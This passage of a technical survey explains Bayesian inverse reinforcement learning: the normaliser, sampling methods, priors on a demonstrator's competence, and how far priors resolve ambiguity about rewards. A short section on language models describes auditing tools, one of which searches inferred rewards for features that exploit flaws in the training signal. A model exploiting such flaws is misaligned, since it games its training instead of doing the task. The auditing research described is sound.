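Ramachandran and Amir tested their Bayesian method in random environments with 10 to 1,000 states and rewards drawn from a Gaussian distribution. One demonstrator had learned by trial and error but stopped before its policy was optimal, and another planned only a limited number of steps ahead. With a uniform prior, the Bayesian method estimated the rewards much more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm did, and its policies lost much less value. Part of this advantage probably came from the choice of demonstrators, because Ng and Russell's algorithm assumes that the demonstrator is optimal.

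In a 16-state environment, the posterior also looked very similar to the actual distribution of rewards that had led to the same trajectory. In the adventure games, the Ising prior gave significantly more accurate rewards than the uniform and Gaussian priors, which treat each state separately.

### The normaliser that depends on the reward

Ramachandran and Amir don't compute the normalising constant of the posterior, because the random walk uses only ratios, in which constants cancel. P(O) cancels because it is the same for every reward, but Z in the likelihood doesn't, because it depends on R. For a single action, Z is the softmax sum, Σ exp(αQ*(s, a, R)), over all the actions available in the state. Their posterior and their proof about the number of steps both leave Z out.

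The omission matters even in the two rooms. Suppose the learner sees the agent move from A to B once, and α = 1:

| Reward (A, B) | Q* of moving | Likelihood without Z, relative to the first row | Correct probability of moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 9 | 1 | 0.71 |
| (1, 1) | 10 | 2.7 | 0.50 |
| (1, 0.8) | 9.82 | 2.3 | 0.46 |

Without Z, the learner assigns the last reward more than twice the likelihood of the first, even though the move was a mistake under the last reward. No Q-value can exceed R_max/(1 − γ), and a reward of R_max everywhere gives every action that value. So without Z, this constant reward, under which the agent has no preferences at all, maximizes the likelihood of any behaviour in any environment.

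*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats a designer's written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. It explains that the normaliser calibrates the inference by stopping the learner from favouring a reward just because it scores every trajectory higher.

Correcting the formula is easy if there are only a few actions, because the learner can compute all their Q-values and add up the exponentials. Choi and Kim include this sum when they present Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood. The sum is much harder to calculate for a robot arm, because it has to cover every path the arm could have taken. Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, give the example of a robot that learns from one demonstration whether to hold a cup horizontally or vertically. The reward for holding it horizontally lies between −12.9 and −5, depending on the angle, while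 the reward for holding it vertically lies between −1.6 and 0. Suppose a person demonstrates the horizontal position, and the robot starts with equal probabilities for the two rewards. With a reliability of 1, the correct probability that the person wants the cup horizontal is 95%. A robot that leaves out the normaliser gets 3%, because the vertical reward is higher at every angle.

Hoegerman and Losey show that a learner can leave out the normaliser if it is the same for every reward. When rewards are weighted sums of features and the weight vector has length 1, this requires the possible feature totals to form a sphere around zero, which is rare in practice. Otherwise, the learner can estimate the normaliser from randomly sampled trajectories or approximate it using the best trajectory. The second approximation becomes accurate as the person becomes more reliable.

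They propose a third method, double Metropolis–Hastings. Whenever the random walk considers a new reward, the robot simulates a trajectory that a person with this reward might demonstrate. Comparing the old and new rewards on the simulated trajectory as well as the real ones makes the normalisers cancel. In three simulated tasks with 100 simulated people each, leaving out the normaliser gave the least accurate estimates of the rewards, and double Metropolis–Hastings gave the most accurate. It also did best when ten people physically corrected a real robot arm.

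### Finding one reward quickly

Much of the later work is about making the calculation faster. Choi and Kim look for the single most probable reward instead of sampling the whole posterior. They prove that the optimal values change smoothly with the rewards almost everywhere, so a program can move step by step towards a peak of the posterior. The program also stores which rewards share an optimal policy, so it doesn't compute the same policy twice.

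They tested this on grids like Abbeel and Ng's, using ten trajectories of 50 steps. On a 32 × 32 grid with 256 features, the resulting policy lost 0.77 in value, compared with 0.90 for PolicyWalk. Both methods used the Gaussian prior from which the true weights were drawn. They report no PolicyWalk results for the problems with the most features, 576 and 1,024.

The prior made much more difference to the estimated reward than to the policy. On a 24 × 24 grid with 144 features, replacing the correct Gaussian prior with a uniform one raised the error in the weights from 1.30 to 8.46, but raised the loss in value only from 0.45 to 0.57.

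Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, published in the same year, use a prior over functions of the features instead of a separate prior for each state. As with the Ising prior, similar states probably have similar rewards, but here the learner also infers which features count when judging similarity. The correlation between the rewards of states x and y is

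exp( −½ Σ Λₖ(xₖ − yₖ)² )

where Λₖ is the learned importance of feature k. If Λₖ is zero, the feature has no effect. This allows the reward to depend on combinations of features in ways that a weighted sum can't express.

They tested the method on a 32 × 32 grid of coloured objects. A cell near an object of the first colour had a positive reward if an object of the second colour was also nearby, and a negative reward otherwise. From 16 or more short demonstrations, the method learned rewards that led to policies as good as those from the true reward, while maximum-entropy IRL with a weighted sum of features did worse. Like Choi and Kim's method, their method returns one reward, so the learner benefits from the prior but gets no measure of how uncertain the answer is.

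### Sampling values instead of rewards

Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, return to sampling the full posterior but reverse the calculation. PolicyWalk proposes rewards and then has to find the optimal Q-values, which is a planning problem. Their method, ValueWalk, proposes Q-values and works out the rewards from them:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

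For example, suppose it proposes the values 9 for moving from A, 8.1 for staying in A, 10 for staying in B and 9.1 for leaving B. The reward for moving from A is then 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, and the reward for staying in B is 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1. The reward for staying in A is 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 0, and the reward for leaving B is 9.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 1. These match the original reward, so the proposed values are its Q-values. The prior still applies to the rewards, and the likelihood, including its normaliser, is computed directly from the Q-values.

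This calculation also shows in which direction the posterior rises, so the walk can take long steps that it is still likely to accept. On small grids, the average time in seconds to produce the equivalent of one independent sample was:

| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with long steps | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

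In the smallest grid, the demonstrator headed for a goal with a reward of 10, where the episode ended. The posterior included slightly negative values for the goal's reward, but only when the rewards elsewhere were negative too. As with the exits added to the two rooms, the agent might be going there to escape something worse.

ValueWalk also works when the state is a list of continuous measurements, as in a simulated lunar lander, but learning such tasks took between 2 and 19 hours. AVRIL, which Chan and van der Schaar published in 2021, took one to five minutes. It uses variational inference, which picks the best approximation to the posterior from a simple family of distributions, such as Gaussians. But AVRIL keeps only one estimate of the Q-values and ties the rewards to it, which makes its posterior much too narrow. In the small grid, it gave the true reward of the goal almost no probability.

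*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas in a method called QVIRL. A neural network gives a mean and a standard deviation for every Q-value and determines how strongly the Q-values are correlated. The correlations matter because behaviour reveals only the differences between Q-values, so the values themselves could all be high or low together. The reward distribution follows from the formula above, with an approximation for the maximum.

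QVIRL was tested on 100 random 8 × 8 grids, with five short demonstrations in each. The range to which it gave a 90% probability contained the true reward in 90% of states, compared with 52% for AVRIL's range. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one 100, QVIRL's policies averaged 71, ValueWalk's 75 and AVRIL's −22.

QVIRL is also the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw pixels. With 20 demonstrations, it scored 19.7 in the Atari game Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, compared with 20.0 and 740 for the best method without a posterior. The learner can also use the uncertainty estimates to choose which situations to see demonstrated next. In the small grids, this worked nearly as well with QVIRL as with ValueWalk.

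### Several demonstrators at once

A set of trajectories may come from people who want different things, and a single reward fitted to all of them may not describe any of them. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) uses a prior that does not fix the number of rewards in advance. The algorithm repeatedly reassigns each trajectory to a group whose members share a reward. A trajectory is more likely to join a group that already has many members and whose reward explains it well, but there is always some chance that it starts a new group with a new reward.

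On a 10 × 10 grid with two kinds of agent, one attracted to red objects and the other to blue ones, the method sorted all 20 trajectories correctly. With a third kind, attracted to black objects, agreement with the true groups fell to between 0.48 and 0.58, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. One grid had no blue objects, so the agents that liked blue could only avoid red. Even on a grid with all three colours, the agents' paths overlapped too much for the method to separate the three kinds reliably.

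### The objectives of language models

Researchers have begun to use IRL to infer what a language model has learned to pursue in training. *IR³* (2026) reconstructs a reward from a trained model's behaviour, without computing a posterior, and searches it for features that exploit flaws in the training signal. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) use Bayesian IRL. They treat each prompt as a state and the model's whole answer as a single action, so there are no later steps to plan for.

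To have a known answer to check against, they first trained language models to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then collected pairs of answers to the same prompts, o⁺ from the trained model and o⁻ from the original one. The inferred reward is a weighted sum, θ·φ(o), of numbers that the language model itself uses to represent the text. The weights have a Gaussian prior centred on zero, and the likelihood of each pair is

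P(o⁺ preferred to o⁻ | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α θ·(φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻))))

With only two options, the normaliser is easy to compute. But the trained model was not given the original model's answer, so the formula describes a choice that did not take place. The method infers the difference between the two models, which may leave out objectives they share.

The inferred reward ranked the trained model's answer higher in 75% of pairs for a 1-billion-parameter model and in 77% for an 8-billion-parameter model. For models trained to be helpful instead, both figures were about 73%.

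The posterior helped detect inputs on which the inferred reward was unreliable. Bou and colleagues added irrelevant keywords to some prompts and tried to identify the answers to those prompts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the variance of the inferred reward scored 0.86 to 0.88, its mean 0.63 to 0.70, and the toxicity classifier 0.55 to 0.58.

They also divided the pairs into five rounds, using the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. They then trained the original model on the mean inferred reward. Training on the reward from the first round produced evasive fragments such as "Edit. And". Training on the rewards from later rounds produced fluent answers and reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward.

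Bou and colleagues conclude that the rounds greatly reduce the ambiguity about the reward. They base this on the log-determinant of the posterior's covariance, which measures the posterior's volume on a log scale. It was −897 after five rounds and −196 after a single-round calculation, with about the same accuracy (75% and 76%). If the reward has one weight for each of the model's 2,048 internal dimensions, the typical weight's standard deviation was about 16% smaller after five rounds. If both calculations used the same pairs, this difference would come from the approximation, because exact Bayesian inference gives the same posterior whether the data arrive all at once or in rounds.

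That approximation also treats the weights as independent. If two features nearly always occur together in the training pairs, the data determine the sum of their weights but not how to divide it between them. A distribution with independent weights can't represent that dependence. Bou and colleagues acknowledge other limits, including the simple form of the reward, the fixed features, the small models and the use of a classifier in place of human judgement.

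## Can preferences be inferred from an agent that pursues them badly?

A parent who loses to a child at chess may be playing badly or losing on purpose, so an observer has to infer the parent's aim and skill together. Ramachandran and Amir's method allows for mistakes, but the user has to specify in advance how reliably the agent chooses. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis drop this requirement and infer the agent's preferences and its policy from the same behaviour.

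Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis start from preference elicitation, which means finding numerical utilities that explain someone's choices. A company might do this by asking customers to choose between pairs of products. The company picks the questions, and one answer doesn't affect the next question unless the company wants it to. In inverse reinforcement learning, each action changes the situation in which the agent makes its next choice, and the learner usually has to work with whatever choices it observes. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis also use the preferences they infer for apprenticeship learning.

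### A prior on competence

The prior has two parts. The reward prior, P(R), is the same as before. The policy prior, P(π | R), is the probability that an agent with reward function R follows policy π, which expresses the learner's belief about the agent's competence. A learner who is sure that the agent never errs assigns all the probability to optimal policies. A learner who thinks that the agent's behaviour is unrelated to its wishes uses the same policy prior for every reward function, so observing the agent never changes the learner's beliefs about the reward.

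The posterior for a recorded trajectory D follows in four steps:

1. If the agent follows π, the probability of D is the probability of its starting state times the product of π(aₜ | sₜ) T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) over all steps.
2. The learner doesn't know π, so for each reward R it averages this probability over all policies, weighted by P(π | R).
3. The transition probabilities don't depend on the policy or the reward, so they come out of the average as a common factor, along with the probability of the starting state.
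4. Bayes' theorem divides by the same expression averaged over all rewards. That expression contains the same factor, which cancels.

The result is

P(R | D) ∝ P(R) ∫ [ Π π(aₜ | sₜ) ] P(π | R) dπ

The cancellation means that luck is not evidence about preferences. If the agent pushes a door that opens half the time, the learner may infer something about what the agent wants from the push, but nothing more from whether the door opens. The learner still needs the transition probabilities for the policy prior, because it can't judge whether an action is competent without knowing what the action does.

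### Estimating reliability and reward together

In their experiments, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis assume softmax choice, as Ramachandran and Amir did, but treat the agent's reliability, η, as unknown. They give η a Gamma prior, a distribution over positive numbers. With their settings, its density is exp(−η), so η has a mean of 1 and a less than 1% chance of exceeding 5.

A simpler prior shows how the inference works in the two rooms. Suppose the rewards are either (0, 1) or (1, 0) for A and B, the reliability is either 1 or 3, and all four combinations are equally likely. The learner sees ten actions, of which seven lead to B and three to A:

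| Preferred room | Reliability | Probability of these actions | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 0.0022 | 91.0% |
| B | 3 | 0.00016 | 6.5% |
| A | 1 | 0.00006 | 2.5% |
| A | 3 | 0.000000003 | 0.0% |

The learner infers that the agent almost certainly prefers room B and is probably not very good at getting there. If it had assumed that the agent was optimal, it would have had to infer from the same ten actions that the agent was indifferent between the rooms.

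With more possible rewards, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis use Metropolis–Hastings sampling. This resembles PolicyWalk, but the program draws each new reward function from the prior, along with a reliability, instead of stepping to a neighbouring one. Whether it accepts the new pair depends only on the ratio of the new likelihood to the current one. The prior doesn't appear in the ratio because it has already determined how often the program proposes each pair. (The pseudocode in the paper also divides by the prior, which would cancel the prior's influence. This looks like a slip, since the formula in the text doesn't do it.)

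A second version also infers the rewards that the agent received at each step. It assumes that each reward is either 1 or 0, with a fixed probability for each state. The program alternates between generating a possible sequence of rewards and updating the reward function to fit that sequence. For example, if the sequence has a reward of 1 on six of nine visits to B, a uniform prior on the probability of that reward becomes a distribution with a mean of 7/11, or about 0.64. This version is useful if the individual rewards are of interest, but it requires a strong assumption about how they arise.

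### The 2011 experiments

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested both versions in two kinds of environment. In the random environments, each of four actions led to a different quarter of the states, though the quarters could overlap. In the mazes, walls filled up to about a quarter of the grid. An attempted move succeeded with probability 0.7 and otherwise took the agent to a random neighbouring square. Each result is an average over 100 randomly generated environments. In each one, a softmax demonstrator produced a single trajectory, which all the methods used.

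They measured a policy's loss by the demonstrator's own reward function, as the shortfall from the best possible value, added up over all starting states:

loss(π) = Σ_s [ V*(s) − V^π(s) ]

In the two rooms, an agent that prefers B by 1 and goes there with probability 0.7 at every step loses 2.7 whichever room it starts in, so its total loss over the two starting rooms is 5.4. A learner that infers the preference correctly and always goes to B loses nothing.

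| Method | Loss compared with the demonstrator's |
|---|---|
| Basic sampler | Lower in every setting, even when the demonstrator was nearly optimal |
| Sampler that also infers payments | Sometimes lower, but less consistently |
| Syed and Schapire's game | About the same |
| Ng and Russell's linear program | No better on average, and often much worse |
| PolicyWalk | No better on average, and often much worse |

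Longer demonstrations helped the two samplers more than the other methods, and the number of states did not affect how the methods compared. Reviewers objected that the loss counts every starting state equally, and that a different weighting might change the ranking. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis checked the results in detail and reported that the basic sampler's policies were strictly better.

They found the result for Syed and Schapire's method slightly disappointing, because in principle it can beat the demonstrator. They suggested that planning for the worst case makes it too conservative. A more specific explanation is that they gave the method one feature for each state, so the feature totals of any policy add up to 1/(1 − γ). A policy that spends more time than the demonstrator in one state must spend less in another, and the opponent in the game can put all the weight on that other state.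 Only a policy that matches the demonstrator's totals exactly is safe against every opponent. In their own driving simulator, Syed and Schapire had used features that a policy could improve all at once, such as speed and the absence of collisions.

The comparison also favoured the samplers because the demonstrators were softmax agents, as the samplers assume, whereas the linear program assumes an optimal agent. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis also used their own implementation of PolicyWalk, which started from the linear program's answer and improved on it only slightly. The experiments therefore show that a learner with the right model of an agent's mistakes can correct them, but not how well it would do with people, whose mistakes may follow another pattern.

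### Correcting mistakes or copying them

Apprenticeship learning by matching reproduces the demonstrator's mistakes. In the example with ten actions, an apprentice that starts in A and goes to B with probability 0.7 at each step earns 6.3 if B is the preferred room. A learner that acts on the posterior goes straight to B and earns 9. There is a 2.5% chance that the demonstrator prefers A, in which case going to B earns only 1 and matching earns 3.7. Averaged over both possibilities, going to B earns 8.8 and matching earns 6.2.

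A more cautious learner could give extra weight to the unlikely case. Bajgar and colleagues let an apprentice maximise either its expected return or a risk-averse measure, such as its average return in the worst few per cent of cases. If the learner here considers only the worst 2% of cases, matching has an average return of 3.7, compared with 1 for going to B.

These calculations depend on the model of the agent's mistakes. Suppose the agent really prefers A but has the two buttons mixed up, so it goes to B whenever it means to go to A. The learner that tries to correct the mistakes now earns 1, while the apprentice that copies them earns 3.7. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found in simulations that treating systematic errors as softmax noise can give worse results than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior.

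An apprentice can also try to correct mistakes without inferring a reward. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) treats each demonstrator's behaviour as a mixture of optimal and suboptimal behaviour, in proportions that depend on the demonstrator's unknown level of expertise. All the demonstrators share the same two components, and the learner tries to match the optimal one. The learner doesn't have to infer what the demonstrators want, but it still needs a model of their mistakes, because the recorded actions aren't labelled as optimal or suboptimal.

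### Several demonstrators with different aims

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf extended the method to several demonstrators, each with its own reward function and reliability. The learner assumes that the demonstrators come from a common population, and estimates the population as well as the individuals. If nine agents clearly prefer B, a single move to B by a tenth makes the learner fairly confident that the tenth prefers B too. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf suggest using the method to study what motivates subjects in behavioural experiments, or to learn from several teachers who prefer to do the same task in different ways.

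The multitask learner was tested on random environments with 20 tasks, each with its own reward function and one 50-step demonstration. A learner that assumed a single reward function for all the demonstrations found better policies than the demonstrators', but the multitask learner did clearly better. As the number of tasks grew, the multitask learner improved and the single-reward learner slowly got worse, because one reward function had to explain more and more different aims.

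In this work, the rewards in each task must be positive and add up to 1. This only partly separates the reward function from the agent's reliability, although Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf say the separation is clear. The restriction rules out doubling every reward, but in the two rooms, an agent with rewards of 0 and 1 and a reliability of 1 behaves exactly like one with rewards of 0.25 and 0.75 and a reliability of 2. The behaviour therefore can't show whether the agent is pursuing a strong preference carelessly or a weak one carefully, and only the prior can make one more probable than the other.

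### A prior on how much the agent loses

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf call the softmax assumption "rather awkward and hard to justify". They instead put a prior on how close the agent is to optimal. A policy is ε-optimal if it loses less than ε compared with an optimal policy from every starting state, and the prior assigns a probability to each value of ε. The learner first infers the agent's policy from its actions. For each value of ε, it then divides the probability equally among the candidate rewards for which that policy is ε-optimal. Finally, it averages over ε.

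Suppose the learner has worked out that the agent goes to B with probability 0.7 at each step, and considers three possible rewards. The agent loses 2.7 if the rewards are (0, 1), 6.3 if they are (1, 0) and nothing if they are (0.5, 0.5). With an exponential prior on ε that has a mean of 2, the calculation is:

| Value of ε | Prior probability | Rewards that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2.7 | 74% | (0.5, 0.5) |
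| From 2.7 to 6.3 | 22% | (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) |
| Above 6.3 | 4% | All three |

Normalising these probabilities gives 86% to (0.5, 0.5), 12% to (0, 1) and 1% to (1, 0). By this calculation the agent is probably indifferent, even though it goes to B more than twice as often as to A. The method has this weakness in general, because an indifferent agent loses nothing whatever it does. A constant reward therefore fits every value of ε, and no other reward can be more probable unless the learner's initial weights favour it. This is harmless for an apprentice, because indifference gives no reason to choose one room over the other, and among the remaining rewards B is the better choice by more than eight to one. But it would mislead a psychologist who wanted to know whether the agent had a preference.

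Unlike the softmax version, this method comes with a limit on the computation it needs. For a finite list of candidate rewards between 0 and 1, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf prove that if the learner samples K policies, the expected error in its estimate of the value function is at most

(2 + ½√(ln K)) / ((1 − γ)√K)

With γ = 0.9 and 10,000 samples, this is 0.35, on a scale where values can reach 10.

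They compared the two priors on a chain of five states. The demonstrator was a reinforcement learner that still explored at random 1% of the time, rather than a softmax agent. With long demonstrations, the optimality prior consistently beat a learner that imitated the demonstrator, while the softmax version improved slowly. The slow improvement may be due to the sampling method rather than the softmax model itself. The softmax version drew its guesses from the prior, and few of them fit a long demonstration well, whereas the optimality version sampled policies that already fitted the data.

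### When no demonstrator is optimal

A learner can also use known limits on the demonstrators' losses instead of probabilities. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* combines such limits with the behaviour of one optimal agent. A racing team, for example, can observe test drivers and trainees as well as professionals. The paper shows that an extra demonstrator provides information only about the mistakes it makes. The agent that waits one step in A before going to B limits how large the loss from staying in A can be, but reveals nothing about the loss from leaving B, because it never leaves B.

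Kim and colleagues do without the optimal agent. In the two rooms, suppose the only demonstrator goes to B with probability 0.9 at each step, and the learner knows that this agent loses at most 0.9. If B is better by d, the agent loses 9 × 0.1 × d, so d is at most 1. If A is better by d, it loses 9 × 0.9 × d, so d is at most 0.11. The learner can therefore rule out a strong preference for A without seeing an optimal agent or assuming anything about why this one makes mistakes. It would learn much less from an agent that tossed a coin. That agent loses 4.5 × d whichever room is better, so a limit on its loss would restrict how strong the preference is but not which room it favours.

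Kim and colleagues prove that a new demonstrator shrinks the feasible set exactly when its limit is lower than its loss under some reward still in the set. They also prove two results about how close the learner can get to the rewards that make the truly optimal policy optimal. The first applies when some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has low limits. The second doesn't require any demonstrator to be nearly optimal, but for every badly wrong reward, there must be a demonstrator whose behaviour rules it out and whose limit is close to its actual loss.

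Methods that fit a single reward to all the data can fail where this one succeeds. Kim and colleagues construct a case with one careful demonstrator, who nearly always picks the better of two options, and many careless ones, who always pick the worse. Suppose the careful one picks correctly 99% of the time, and maximum-entropy IRL uses reliability values of 10 for that demonstrator and 1 for each of the others. With forty careless demonstrators, the method rates the worse option higher by the largest possible amount. The feasible set allows the worse option an advantage of only about 0.01, because the careful demonstrator's limit still applies however many others disagree. Kim and colleagues show that methods that learn from rankings of the demonstrators can also choose the wrong reward, even when the rankings are correct.

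In one of their grid experiments, each new demonstrator knew one more shortcut than the last. The optimal policy's shortfall under the inferred reward fell from 0.428 with one demonstrator to 0.002 with twenty. With maximum-entropy IRL, it fell from 0.594 to 0.330. They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to score answers to arithmetic problems that required up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "multiply". Each of five demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. The model scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 32%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

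The limits are hard to set in practice. A loss is an amount of reward, so the learner has to fix the scale of the reward before a limit means anything. Kim and colleagues do this by requiring the rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1. Someone must then judge how much a demonstrator loses under a reward function that nobody knows yet. If the learner sets the limit for the agent in the two rooms at 0.09 instead of 0.9, it will conclude that B is better by at most 0.1 and exclude the true difference of 1. The learner can't detect this error by checking whether the feasible set is empty, because a constant reward satisfies every limit.

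## Does a prior resolve the ambiguity or only fill it in?

A Bayesian learner can assign probabilities to the answers to questions that the agent's behaviour leaves open. In the two rooms, behaviour depends only on the difference between the two rewards, but whether the agent would take an exit worth 0 depends on whether the better room's reward is positive. A learner that has never seen an exit can still compute the probability that the agent would take it, but that probability will depend partly on the prior, however long the learner watches the agent.

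### What unlimited data leave to the prior

Suppose that two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, give the same probability to every set of trajectories D that the learner might see. Then Bayes' theorem gives

P(R₁ | D) / P(R₂ | D) = [P(D | R₁) / P(D | R₂)] × [P(R₁) / P(R₂)] = P(R₁) / P(R₂)

The two reward functions give the observed behaviour equal likelihood, so the likelihoods cancel in the posterior odds. The odds stay at their prior value however much data the learner collects.

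The same reasoning covers a whole set of rewards that fit equally well. Let θ stand for whatever the behaviour can determine, such as the difference R(B) − R(A) for a softmax agent in the two rooms. The likelihood of a reward depends only on its θ, so the posterior splits into two factors:

P(R | D) = P(θ | D) × P(R | θ)

As data accumulate, the first factor puts nearly all its probability on the true θ. The second factor is the prior distribution over the rewards that share that θ, and it doesn't depend on the data.

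Statisticians and economists worked this out for other kinds of model. SanMartin and Gonzalez (2010) recount Kadane's 1975 argument that identification is a property of the likelihood. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, points out that a Bayesian analysis is always possible if the prior is proper (its total probability is 1), but that there is "no Bayesian free lunch", because for some quantities the posterior is identical to the prior. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) derives the limit of the posterior when the data can narrow the answer only to a region. The prior then determines how the probability is spread within that region.

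In the exit example, suppose the learner starts with a uniform prior from −1 to 1 for each room's reward, so the probability that B's reward is positive is 1/2. Once the learner has seen an optimal agent go to B and stay there, only the triangle from the earlier example remains. The triangle has area 2, and B's reward is negative in a corner of it with area 1/2. The probability that B's reward is positive is therefore 3/4.

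If the agent is a softmax agent with a known temperature, the learner eventually finds out that B is better by exactly 0.5. As A's reward can't be below −1, B's reward must lie between −0.5 and 1, and every value in this range is equally likely. The probability that it is positive is 1/1.5 = 2/3. Another million steps in the same rooms would leave it at 2/3. Other priors give other answers:

| Prior for each room's reward | Probability that B's reward is positive, if B is better | The same, if B is better by exactly 0.5 |
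|---|---|---|
| Uniform from −1 to 1 | 75% | 67% |
| Uniform from −10 to 10 | 75% | 51% |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 75% | 64% |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Uniform from −1 to 0 | 0% | 0% |

In the first three rows, the behaviour changes the probability only because the prior links B's reward to the difference between the rooms. Under the Gaussian prior, the sum of the two rewards is independent of their difference, so no amount of data changes the learner's beliefs about the sum, as in Poirier's result.

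The Gaussian prior also leads the learner to rule out rewards that fit the behaviour perfectly. Once it knows the difference between the two rewards, its 95% interval for B's reward runs from −1.14 to 1.64. An agent with rewards of 2.5 in A and 3 in B would behave exactly the same way, but no further data from these rooms would bring 3 into the interval. Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, prove more generally that, in large samples, the Bayesian region of highest probability leaves out part of the set that fits the data, whereas confidence sets, the usual non-Bayesian tool, extend beyond the edges of that set.

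### What a prior can add

The statistician Dennis Lindley wrote in 1971 that unidentifiability "causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach", a remark that SanMartin and Gonzalez call famous. In his defence, 2/3 is what someone with the first prior in the table should believe after watching the agent, and that figure also shows the remaining uncertainty. A learner that picked a single reward function from the feasible set would predict either that the agent stays or that it leaves, with no sign that the other prediction fits equally well.

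A prior can also contain real knowledge. If the rooms are two workplaces and the learner knows that the agent likes the work in both, a prior from 0 to 1 is reasonable and the agent will almost certainly stay. The knowledge can come from watching other agents. If 90 out of 100 similar agents stayed in B when they had an exit, the learner has good grounds for giving the next agent about a 90% probability of staying, although nothing in that agent's own behaviour supports the figure. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's multitask model similarly estimates a shared prior from several demonstrators.

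*Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) shows that in some models a prior can even identify a parameter that the likelihood alone leaves open, without fixing its value in advance. Suppose the learner believes that every agent's two rewards are independent draws from a uniform distribution between 0 and c, where c is unknown but the same for everyone. The gap between the two rewards is then c/3 on average. By watching many agents, the learner can estimate c, and with it the average reward, c/2, without seeing an exit.

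But if the agents' rewards actually lie between −c and 0, the gaps look the same. The learner will then become more and more certain that the average reward is c/2 when it is −c/2. Data from more agents would not expose the error, because the learner can identify the average only by assuming that rewards are positive.

### No prior is neutral

A learner without such knowledge might choose a uniform prior in order to favour no answer, but a prior can be uniform under one description of the agent and not under another. With a uniform prior on both rewards, learning that the difference between the rooms is 0.5 gave a probability of 2/3 that B's reward is positive. The learner could instead describe the agent by B's reward and the difference, with the two independent and B's reward uniform from −1 to 1. Learning the difference then leaves the probability at 1/2. If the learner uses A's reward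 and the difference in the same way, the probability is 3/4.

A related problem, found by Lazzati and Metelli, is that a uniform prior over rewards isn't uniform over policies. In their example, an agent in the first of two states can stay there or move permanently to the second, where it has a choice of two actions. Each action has its own reward, drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. A very patient agent can ignore the one-off reward for moving, so staying is best only if its reward is higher than both rewards in the second state, which has a probability of 1/3. Two of the four deterministic policies stay, differing only in what the agent would do in the second state, so each has a probability of 1/6 rather than 1/4.

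Lazzati and Metelli call this a bias because they want a learner without knowledge to treat all policies alike, but it isn't clearly a fault. The second state offers two chances of a high reward and the first offers one, so someone who knew nothing else about the agent could sensibly expect it to move. Lazzati and Metelli also prove that, for optimal agents, the imbalance disappears on average if the transition probabilities are also drawn at random.

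A more practical danger is that a single estimate doesn't show how much of it came from the prior. Three learners with uniform priors from 0 to 1, −1 to 1 and −1 to 0 could watch the same agent until they all knew that the difference was 0.5. Their average estimates of B's reward would still be 0.75, 0.25 and −0.25, respectively. Someone who saw only one of these estimates might think the agent's behaviour alone had determined it.

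One remedy is to draw conclusions about the whole set of rewards that fit, rather than a single point in it. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) develops a way to do this without a prior over the points in the set. In the two-room example, such a learner would report the difference between the rooms' rewards, with a margin of error, but not their level. That is enough for a psychologist who wants to know which room the agent prefers, but an apprentice at the exit still has to decide whether to leave, and that depends on the level.

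### The mean or the most probable reward?

A learner that must choose one reward function can take the mean of the posterior or its highest peak. Ramachandran and Amir favour the mean because it minimises the expected squared error. They also expect the posterior in IRL problems to have several peaks, as in their four-state example, so the highest peak would represent only one of the explanations.

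The posterior's peak can mislead even when there is only one. With the Gaussian prior in the two rooms and an optimal agent that goes to B, the most probable reward function is 0 in both rooms, because the prior's peak lies on the edge of the feasible set. A learner that relied on the posterior's peak would conclude that the agent has no preference. The posterior mean at least ranks B above the other room.

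Choi and Kim argue for the peak, the most probable reward function. They object that the mean averages over all reward functions, including those under which the observed actions would be mistakes, so it may not fit the observed actions itself. Their example has five states in a chain. One action moves the agent right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always takes it back to the left end. The true rewards are 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between, so the first action is best everywhere. The learner sees the best action in every state and has to estimate only the rewards at the two ends. The most probable reward function gives the correct policy in every state, but the mean makes going back the best action at the left end. With a uniform prior, the mean gives the wrong action in two states.

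The first version of this example favours the most probable reward over the mean more than it appears to. Choi and Kim centre the prior on the true rewards, 0.1 and 1, with a variance of 1, but also restrict both rewards to the range from 0 to 1. The restricted prior still peaks at the true rewards, but its means are about 0.47 and 0.54, so only the most probable reward starts from the truth.

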